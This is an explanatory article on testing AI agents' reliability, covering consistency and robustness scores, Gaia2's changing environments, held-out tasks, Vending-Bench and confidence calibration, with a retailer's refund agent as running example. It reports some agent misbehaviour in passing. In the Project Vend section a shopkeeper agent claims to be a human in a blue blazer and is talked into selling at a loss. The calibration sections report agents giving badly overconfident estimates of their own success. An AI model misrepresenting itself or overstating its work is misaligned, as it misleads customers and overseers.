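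robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1

The ratio should be reported alongside the accuracy, because an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The ratio is also capped at 1, so chance can lower a score but can't raise it above 1. An unaffected agent that happens to get 82% and then 78% scores 0.95, but if the results come in the opposite order, it scores 1 instead of 1.05. A score slightly below 1 may therefore be due to chance.

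The safety score multiplies how often the agent breaks a constraint by how serious the breaches are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The bands are lenient, because GPT-4o is instructed to treat exposed personal data as a high-severity problem and score it 6 to 8 out of 10, but the conversion counts scores in that range as medium.

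Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because the most serious violations are rare. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have almost the same average as one that always behaves well, so they treat safety as a limit an agent must not cross.

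Leaving safety out of the average only partly solves this problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits trivial violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that does grave harm (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. One agent on the dashboard scored 0.97 despite breaking a constraint in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.5, so a retailer would learn more from a list of the violations than from the score.

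### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard's combined scores for the two benchmarks show where the agents differ:

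| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Most agents handled faults and changed formats almost perfectly, but casually rewording the requests reduced their successes by about 14% on average. The drop was larger on GAIA. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, but on the open web, interpreting a request slightly differently can lead to a completely different search.

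However, the paraphrases aren't perfectly equivalent to the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other paraphrases may have lost a detail, and a GAIA answer has to match the key almost exactly. Some of the 14% may therefore be due to the paraphrases rather than the agents.

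The newest models broke far fewer constraints. The most common violation was still a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund, the kind a retailer would care about most.

### Why weak agents can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. The dashboard gives this some support. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.63 for repeating its actions in the same order, while one with 28% accuracy scored 0.75.

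A simpler explanation for outcomes is that weak agents fail consistently. An agent with average accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and rises towards 1 as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The dashboard scores have the same U shape. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, have an outcome consistency of 0.81 to 0.87. The eight between 44% and 71% score 0.55 to 0.73. The two at 28% score about 0.70, and the least accurate, at 17%, scores 0.80.

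*ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents reconstruct a circuit by experimenting on its pins, shows the same effect. Two of the models tested had nearly identical scores on both runs only because they scored close to zero each time. Using pass^k to choose an agent avoids mistaking consistent failure for reliability, because a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to the score.

The same problem affects the headline result. The lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard succeeds on 17% of tasks but has an overall reliability of 0.69, so even a perfect successor could gain only 0.31. It makes more sense to compare the proportional drop in each shortfall. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest, the failure rate fell by about 70% and the shortfall in reliability by about 58%. Reliability still trails accuracy on this comparison, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.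 An overall score of 0.87 is also not a probability. Engineers usually define reliability as the chance of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody can yet specify those conditions for agents.

### How hard were the tests?

The fault scores are near-perfect partly because few faults reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, each call fails with probability 0.2, but the program that injects the faults also retries the failed call up to three times, with a chance of recovery of 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2.1% of calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls would see no error in about four out of five runs.

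More frequent faults do more damage, though how much depends on the task. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests faults that can leave an action done but unconfirmed. On a task that involved activating a customer's account, the ordinary agent's success rate fell from 92% with few faults to 64% with many. With a wrapper around its tools that checked what had happened, the agent stayed at 100%. On an invoice task, the ordinary agent's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, the refund agent could pay again.

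Changes in format were also mild, as the study used the middle of three strengths and left out the severe one, which abbreviates field names and adds irrelevant text. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that even purely cosmetic changes to the desktop could make repeated success less likely. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, a ratio of 0.96, but pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a ratio of 0.91. GPT-5 had a similar drop that could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5 had almost none. A robustness ratio based on average accuracy can therefore understate the effect of such changes.

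Rabanser and colleagues also warn that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The effect seems to depend on the model. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' word choices, pass^3 rose by about 5 points for two and fell by about 6 for the third.

The study is also limited by its use of two benchmarks, a single scaffold for each, and an AI judge for safety. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The scaffold may matter most. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed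 on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs, since each task was attempted only once per scaffold. Still, the retailer can't assume that a published reliability profile applies to its own agent.

### Would a more capable agent make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that developers cannot yet rely on improving accuracy alone to make agents reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant for now because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones they master. Below 100%, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that people can find and fix, while an equally accurate agent fails on different tasks in each run.

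The reply is right about the logic, as the steady and erratic agents show, but the objection gets stronger well before 100%. At 99% accuracy, pass^5 is at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%, however the failures are spread. Rabanser and colleagues argue in their post that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictability stops mattering. Their threshold is a judgement about how much harm the remaining failures do. A retailer with 10,000 requests a month would have 100 wrong decisions at 99% accuracy and 10 at 99.9%, and it may well be able to afford ten wrong refunds.

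Later studies give the objection some support. Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times on CORE-Bench. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The agents succeeded 93% of the time on average, which left little room for their results to vary between runs.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gives stronger evidence, from agents that diagnose faults in software systems. Moving from a model called Luna to a more capable one called Sol raised pass@3, the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts, by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved on only some attempts fell from between 32% and 36% to 7% or 8%, so pass^3, the share solved on all three, rose by roughly 30 points. Most of the benefit of the better model was therefore reliability. One agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and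 76% on three passes through the same cases, a range wide enough to reverse its ranking against a rival.

Other results suggest that the problem persists. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. This variation barely showed in the average score, because earlier successes tended to get worse on repetition and earlier failures tended to get better. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that ReliabilityBench, which combines repeated runs with rewording and tool faults, found that neither larger models nor more complex designs guarantee reliability under stress. GPT-6 Astra passed both of its runs on 28% of the 18 circuit tasks in *ChiProgramBench*, or 39% when it also received a description of what the circuit does. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both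 on 33%, with or without the description. The tasks are hard, and 18 are too few to distinguish the two models.

More capable models seem to become more dependable on tasks they have nearly mastered, and the slow progress in the original study is partly due to a measure that rewards consistent failure. But greater capability doesn't make models reliable on tasks that are still difficult for them, and an average score doesn't show which tasks those are.

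### Testing the refund agent

The retailer has 200 past requests. Giving each one five ordinary runs, five runs with different paraphrases, one run with faults and one with changed formats would take 2,400 attempts, all on a copy of the shop's systems so that no real money moves. The faults should include a payment that succeeds without a confirmation. Having a person read the paraphrases would help catch any that change the request, for example by omitting the order number.

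The most useful output is probably the list of requests that the agent got right on one to four runs out of five. Some of these requests will be badly specified. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state what the grader would check, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the refund agent's decisions vary because the policy is vague, the retailer should rewrite the policy before looking for a better model.

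Reviewers can also use logs to spot possible errors when there is no answer key. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Models were right 90.2% of the time when they chose nearly the same tools in the same order on each run, and 61.2% of the time when the order varied a lot. Differences in the details they passed to the tools weren't linked to accuracy. A varied order is a good reason to check the answers more closely, but a consistent order doesn't prove they are right, because easy tasks probably produce both consistent tool use and right answers.

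Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent for brainstorming should give different ideas each time, and that an agent whose work a person reviews can be less reliable than one that acts alone. The minimum scores therefore depend on the job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate, so that good robustness can't make up for frequent rule-breaking, and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. The minimum for consistency also has to allow for the number of runs. If the retailer wants a true consistency of 0.80 and makes five runs per request, it should require a measured score of 0.84.

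## Testing in changing environments and on unseen tasks

Rewording a request or breaking a tool shows how steady an agent is when the rest of the task stays the same. In most benchmarks, nothing happens until the agent acts, but in a real shop, the courier may find the lost parcel or the customer may withdraw the claim while the refund agent is reading the order. The agent will also get requests unlike any in the test. Evaluators can build environments that change while the agent works, use tasks newer than the model's training data, hold back tasks that match what the agent is supposed to handle, or have the agent run a simulated business for a long time.

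### A simulated phone with a running clock

τ-bench and SWE-bench pause the environment while the agent works, as *ARE* (2025) points out. ARE, short for Agents Research Environments, is Meta's platform for building simulations that don't pause, and Gaia2 is a benchmark that runs on it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, describe a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools for using them. The phone comes in ten versions, which they call universes. Each holds the contacts, messages and appointments of a different invented owner. People wrote 800 tasks for these phones.

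The writer of a task also writes a schedule of events. An event can happen at a set time, a set interval after another event, or once some condition is true. For example, a friend might reply a minute after the agent writes to her. Some events send the agent a notification, which the scaffold adds to the model's input before its next step. By default the agent gets notifications of new emails, messages and calendar changes, but it has to look for other changes itself, such as a new product in the shopping app. The clock runs while the model generates text, so the friend's reply can arrive before the model has finished. If the agent decides to wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so a task that would take hours finishes in minutes.

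*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one task in detail. The agent must add a wine bar visit to the calendar and email a guest, Deniz. It should book a cab and message a group of colleagues only if Deniz confirms within three minutes. Two other people write first, and then Deniz accepts. One agent system checked each message as it arrived, recognised Deniz's reply and finished the task. Another waited three minutes, concluded that Deniz had not confirmed, and stopped.

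This design tests a form of covariate shift, because the agent meets situations that a paused benchmark never contains. It is also highly repeatable, because the same starting state and schedule produce the same events. However, the design loses some realism. An AI model invented most of the phones' contents, and the builders didn't enforce every link between apps, so a message may mention a photo that isn't in the files. The owner's friends also send prewritten replies.

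### The seven splits

Gaia2 divides its tasks into seven splits. The first five in the table have 160 tasks each, and the other two, Noise and Agent2Agent, reuse a subset of 160 tasks under altered conditions. The table shows the success rates of OpenAI's GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, averaged over three runs.

| Split | What the agent has to do | Minimal | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
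| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 31.9% | 52.7% | 69.2% |
| Search | Gather facts from several apps | 26.2% | 64.2% | 79.6% |
| Ambiguity | Notice an unclear or impossible request and ask | 20.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Adaptability | Change course when something new happens | 19.2% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Noise | Cope with tool failures and irrelevant events | 13.1% | 28.3% | 35.4% |
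| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 11.5% | 24.6% | 17.9% |

At high effort, GPT-5 had the best overall score of any model in the study, 42.1%, the plain average of the seven splits. If the subset is typical of the whole benchmark, GPT-5's 35.4% with noise should be compared with 48%, its average on the first five splits. By that comparison, noise reduced the agent's successes by about a quarter. Rabanser and colleagues' injected faults caused a much smaller loss, perhaps partly because Gaia2's noise also includes altered tools and distractions such as spam.

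### Grading only the actions that change something

In a changing environment, grading has to cover when the agent acted as well as what it did. Gaia2's grader compares the agent's actions with a reference list from the task's writer. It checks only write actions, which change something, such as sending an email or placing an order, so extra searches don't affect the grade. The agent must complete every action on the list, using the right tools the right number of times and with the right details. An action that depends on another must come after it, and timed actions must fall within a set window. A program compares exact details such as ID numbers, and an AI judge compares free text.

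Gaia2's grader agreed with people's marks on 98% of 450 attempts they had already marked, while an AI judge working alone agreed on 72%. The AI judge was mainly too lenient, as only 53% of the attempts it passed were real successes, compared with 99% for Gaia2's grader.

A later Meta study, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), found lower agreement. It tested four versions of the grader on 414 human-marked attempts, and they agreed with people 88% to 89% of the time. The study's figures imply that the version it adopted disagreed with people on about 47 attempts. In about 45 of those, a fixed rule rather than the AI judge had rejected work that people accepted. Gaia2 scores may therefore be somewhat too low.

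The strictness is useful because, as the *Gaia2* team warns in slides for a talk, a grader that checks only the final state can approve an agent that destroys something and then repairs it. Counting actions catches this, but it also fails agents that make a harmless mistake and correct it, as Caciolai and colleagues found when linguists read the logs. Before writing the grader, the retailer has to decide whether the refund agent passes if it pays a customer $80 instead of $60 and takes back the extra $20 a minute later.

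### Why more thinking lowered the timed score

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 on most splits but hurt it on timed tasks. The model passed about 25 of 480 timed attempts at minimal effort, 11 at low effort and none at high effort. Froger and colleagues then reran the timed tasks without counting the time models spent generating text. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4%, overtaking Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

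GPT-5 worked out what to do on 34.4% of the timed tasks, but always too late, so it completed none of them by the deadline. A benchmark that pauses while the agent thinks would have counted those late answers as successes. Speed was only part of the problem, because nearly two thirds of the attempts failed even when thinking time was not counted.

The zero also depends on server speed and the study's scaffold, not only on the model. Faster servers would raise a model's score, and a busy service would lower it. Some of the timed tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, but the scaffold takes only one action at a time. Human annotators could solve every Gaia2 task but took longer than any of the models, partly because they had to work through the simulator's own interface, so the zero doesn't mean that people are quicker.

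Froger and colleagues conclude that agents should think briefly about routine steps and at length only about hard ones. For the retailer, the more immediate advice is to test the agent on the service the retailer will use, with time passing while the agent works. Most refund decisions can wait two minutes, but a request to stop a parcel has to be handled before the van leaves.

### Newer models on Gaia2

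GPT-5 dates from 2025, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had it in first place in mid-2026, with no entry more recent than September 2025. Caciolai and colleagues published newer scores in August 2026 for four of the splits:

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original study | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 82.1% | 25.6% | 39.2% |
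| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 84.0% | 58.0% | 63.9% |

GPT-5.4 ran in a different scaffold and at its default reasoning effort, so its result is not evidence that OpenAI's models got worse at handling ambiguity. In the original study, lower effort alone reduced GPT-5's score from 51.9% to 39.6%. The comparison between the two newer models is safer. Even Claude Opus 4.7 was far from dependable, solving only 49.4% of the adaptability tasks and 43.2% of the ambiguous ones on all three attempts.

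The newest results on timed tasks come from Feng and colleagues, who used a small subset of 32 tasks. With a plain scaffold, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 8 (25.0%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 9 (28.1%). With so few tasks, the true rates could lie anywhere between about 13% and 45%. These scores are comparable with GPT-5's score of zero only if thinking time counted towards the time limit in the same way.

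Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that a changing environment can alter which agent performs best. AOrchestra is a system in which one agent delegates work to others. Using Gemini 3 Flash, it beat a plain agent by 76.4% to 69.1% on GAIA, the older benchmark of research questions. On Gaia2 it lost by 39.8% to 46.9%, but that gap is only about nine tasks and could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for AutoAgents, which chooses its team of agents before the work starts and solved none of the 32 adaptability tasks with any of three models. The plain agent solved between 7 and 12.

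Caciolai and colleagues mainly studied another covariate shift that many shops will face, a change of language. They translated the tasks into ten languages. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved at least once in three attempts fell from 82.7% in English to an average of 73.6% in the other languages. The share it solved every time fell by almost twice as much, 17.5 points. They attribute 55% of the model's losses to the model, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the grader. A retailer that tests only in English could easily miss this drop, particularly if it counts a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds.

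### Tasks newer than the training data

Time passes while an agent works on a Gaia2 task, but the agent may already have seen the task in training. Gaia2's 800 tasks are public, and researchers already train models on some of them, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026).

A time split avoids this problem by using only tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records the date of each problem for this purpose. A time split tests covariate shift, because recent tasks differ from older ones, and also concept drift if the right answers have changed. In Holzinger and Colletti's grid, a time split fills a cell where the test period is later than the training cut-off.

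A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones, because the new ones may simply be harder. A second model can help to separate the two explanations. Let model A's training data end between the old tasks and the new ones, and let model B's end before either set appeared. Then

effect of familiarity = (A's score on old tasks − A's score on new tasks) − (B's score on old tasks − B's score on new tasks)

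Suppose model A scores 70% on the old problems and 55% on the new ones, while model B scores 50% and 44%. B had seen neither set, so its 6-point drop reflects the greater difficulty of the new problems. If that difficulty affects both models equally, it explains 6 points of A's 15-point drop, and the other 9 reflect A's familiarity with the old problems. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison between old and new problems when they disguised software projects.

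Results are hard to repeat because a task stops being new as soon as a later model trains on it. Benchmark builders then have to replace the tasks, so scores from different months come from different tests. Each new batch is also likely to be small, and a score of 80% on 40 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Even when a task is new, an agent with web access may find a published solution.

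Another approach is to keep the tasks secret. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has 135 game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to discover the goal by experimenting. Some are public, some semi-private and some fully private. The blogger ddxgz reports that in the foundation's early results on the semi-private set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%.

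Those scores were soon outdated. The Decoder later reported that Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark by a wide margin and that six of the 25 public demonstration environments had been solved. Opus 5 also scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the two earlier versions. Keeping test tasks secret stops developers from training models on those exact tasks, but they can still improve their models on tasks of the same general type.

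### Matching the hold-out to the claim

A hold-out set consists of tasks that developers don't see while they build the agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued that the right hold-out depends on how general the agent is supposed to be. They distinguished four levels, which would look like this for the retailer:

| What the agent is for | What to hold back | Example |
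|---|---|---|
| One task under stable conditions | New cases of the same kind | Other refund requests from the same months |
| One task under changing conditions | Cases from different conditions | Refund requests from a new country |
| Many tasks in one field | Whole types of task | Exchanges and delivery complaints |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | Bookkeeping or travel booking |

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they examined in 2024 lacked a suitable hold-out. Seven had none and no sign that one was planned. Without a hold-out, developers can unintentionally build an agent around the quirks of the test. The researchers illustrated this with WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

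*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* splits Gaia2 by universe, so the phones in the test hold different data from the phones in training. This is better than splitting the tasks at random, because the agent can't benefit from having learned one owner's contacts. But the apps and tools are the same on every phone, so a good score shows that the agent can serve a new owner but doesn't show whether it could use a different calendar app.

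If the retailer sets aside 40 of its 200 past requests at random, it tests only the first level. Holding back the most recent month would better match the conditions the agent will face, as would holding back one product line if the shop plans to add more. The hidden requests also become less useful with reuse, because each time a developer looks at the score and adjusts the agent, they become a little more like training material. Keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the answer key. People found the errors in τ-bench because its tasks were public.

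### A simulated shop and a real one

Most tests end after one task, so an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. It orders stock, sets prices and tries to make money. Overpaying for stock in one week leaves less to spend in the next, so the agent causes some of the shifts it has to handle. Researchers can also run the simulation many times with different models. In the original version, however, a formula calculated customers' purchases from prices and other conditions.

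Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then helped Anthropic open a real shop, run by Claude Sonnet 3.7, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the model was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and message customers on Slack.

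Conversations with customers changed the agent's task. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The agent also claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer, and the shop lost money over time. The original simulation used a sales formula instead of customers who could plead or set traps, so it could not test whether the agent would refuse a bad bargain from a persuasive customer. For an agent that decides refunds, that ability to refuse may be the most important thing to test.

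In a second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and put an AI "CEO" in charge of the shopkeeper. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the shop became profitable, but that the agents still had serious weaknesses when working alone. Because the model and the management changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

The real shop is also a limited test. It was a single business, and nobody can rerun the same months with another model. Its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed provoking the agent, so they were probably harder on it than ordinary shoppers would be. A real trial is most useful for finding out what a simulation lacks. The retailer could collect the excuses, threats and invented promises that customers use on its staff, then have the simulated customers use them in its next test.

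### Choosing among the designs

The choice of test depends on which change would do the most damage. If the main danger is that an order changes while the agent is working on it, the retailer needs a test environment where orders change mid-task. It can take 30 past requests and add one event to each, such as a colleague approving the refund by hand. The event should arrive before the agent's decision in some runs, between decision and payment in others, and after payment in the rest, because each timing can cause a different mistake. A retailer choosing between models learns more from new or hidden tasks, where memorised solutions can't distort the ranking. A long simulation is worth running only if the agent's earlier decisions affect its later ones, as they would if it could set the shop's refund limits.

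A harder or newer test isn't necessarily more like real use. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 84.0% of Gaia2's search tasks and scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, but we can't infer from either score how many refund requests it would handle correctly. Benchmark builders also have a reason to favour difficult tasks, since easy ones eventually fail to distinguish between models. Froger and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their tasks using a baseline agent. They also tried combining three or more abilities in a single task, but stopped because the results were unnatural and hard to interpret.

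Difficult tests help expose failures, but they can't show how often those failures will occur. To estimate that, the retailer needs to know what share of live requests each kind of difficulty affects. If something changes midway through 2% of refund requests, an agent that fails all of them loses only two percentage points of overall success. Those failures might still matter if each one means paying a refund twice, but it is worth counting the interruptions in the retailer's records before spending a month on a simulator.

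## Testing whether the agent's confidence can be trusted

An agent that sometimes fails is less of a problem if its confidence drops on the requests it gets wrong, because the retailer can have staff check those requests. To test whether its confidence does drop, the evaluator has to choose how to obtain a confidence figure for each request, then compare those figures with the outcomes.

### Ways to get a confidence figure

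The simplest way to find out how confident an agent is is to ask it. Rabanser and colleagues do this after the task. They give the agent its full record of the attempt and ask it to consider whether it met errors or skipped steps, then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because users of the leading commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities.

An agent's confidence may rise after it finishes a task because its own work looks plausible. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a coding task involving a browser's dark mode. Before starting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a setting. Given the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

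Asking beforehand avoids this, but the agent doesn't yet know what it will run into, such as a courier's record that contradicts the customer. An answer given partway through reflects an approach the agent may soon drop. In one example from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent searched for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when a new search led it to the right man.

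Evaluators can also infer confidence from agreement between runs. If the refund agent approves a request in nine runs out of ten, its confidence is 90%. This takes ten runs instead of one, and an agent that misreads the policy the same way every time will look certain. Li and colleagues tried ten measures of this kind on two models, with eight runs per question. Most of them were worse at predicting success than asking the agent at the end how confident it was.

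Evaluators with access to a model's internals can predict an agent's success without asking how confident it is. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three small open models, and did better than methods based on the models' output. A retailer that rents a commercial model can't use this approach because it doesn't have access to the model's internals.

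### Three ways to score confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, the evaluator sorts the attempts into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and calculates

calibration error = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of attempts in the bin and N is the total.

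Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a count of pairs. Pair every success with every failure, and then

AUROC = (pairs where the success has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

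The Brier score covers both properties. With c for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

The Brier score for a task is the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence, c, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c = p. An agent therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

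Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed on eight.

| Agent | Confidence on the 8 successes | Confidence on the 2 failures | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Informative | 95% | 20% | 0.08 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 98% | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but all 16 pairs are ties, so its confidence doesn't help the retailer find the two failures. The informative agent has a worse calibration error but is far more useful. The overconfident agent also separates its failures perfectly, but this helps only someone who knows to set the cutoff between 98% and 99%.

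The calibration error also depends on how confidence is binned. With a single bin from 0% to 100%, the informative agent's error would be zero, because its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes the Brier score one of its main measures partly so that a constant, uninformative forecast doesn't look strong.

The Brier score has its own bias, which favours agents with extreme success rates. An agent that always states its true average success rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but 0.03 at 97%. Rabanser and colleagues use one minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so an agent can gain on it just by getting more tasks right. Evaluators can correct for this with the Brier skill score:

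skill = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p))

The constant agent gets 0, the informative one 0.94 and the overconfident one −0.20. Ten tasks are far too few for a real test. An agent that reports 80% confidence but has a true success rate of 60% would succeed on eight or more of them about one time in six, and would then look well calibrated.

### Recent models are better calibrated, but still miss their own failures

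Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models generally the best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, the models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but it was no better at indicating which questions they had got wrong.

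The study's detailed plots make the τ-bench result look less impressive. All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, and for most of them, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The improvement on τ-bench therefore started from a very low level. It was also measured on only 26 tasks, and an agent with 80% accuracy fails only about five of them per run. On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by setting aside their least confident answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 was actually underconfident.

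### How a wrong answer key creates overconfidence

The faulty τ-bench tasks made agents look more overconfident than they were. Suppose, for example, that the refund agent decides 90 of 100 requests correctly, reports 90% confidence on average, and is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the answer key wrongly rejects nine of the 90 correct decisions, chosen at random, measured success falls to 81% and the agent looks overconfident by nine percentage points.

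Its discrimination gets even worse. Now 19 decisions count as failures, and nine of them are correct decisions with the same high confidence as the successes. AUROC drops from 1 to (10 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) / 19, or about 0.76. An evaluator who sees an agent fail with high confidence should therefore check the answer key before blaming the agent. A lenient grader has the opposite effect on calibration and can hide real overconfidence.

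### Can agents predict their own success?

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether an agent's confidence can be trusted, using 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Three models wrote the code, and a second copy of each estimated the chance of success. The estimator could read files but not run code. It gave estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the result. In another version, the researchers instructed it to look for bugs before giving a number.

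| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every model was badly overconfident, and its estimates of success were little better than chance at separating the tasks it completed from those it failed. Estimates made before the work seem to have been slightly more informative than those made after it, but with 100 tasks the differences could be luck. Falling confidence during the work wasn't a useful sign of failure either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

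SWE-Bench Pro has many faulty tests, so some of the measured overconfidence isn't real. Based on the engineers' figures from OpenAI's audit, the tests might reject good work on about 25% of the tasks. Even if the 100 tasks had the same share of faults, and each model had solved every affected task but been marked wrong, the true success rates would be only about 60%, 47% and 52%. The models would still be overconfident by at least 13, 30 and 9 points, compared with the measured 38, 55 and 34. The same faults probably lowered the AUROC figures too.

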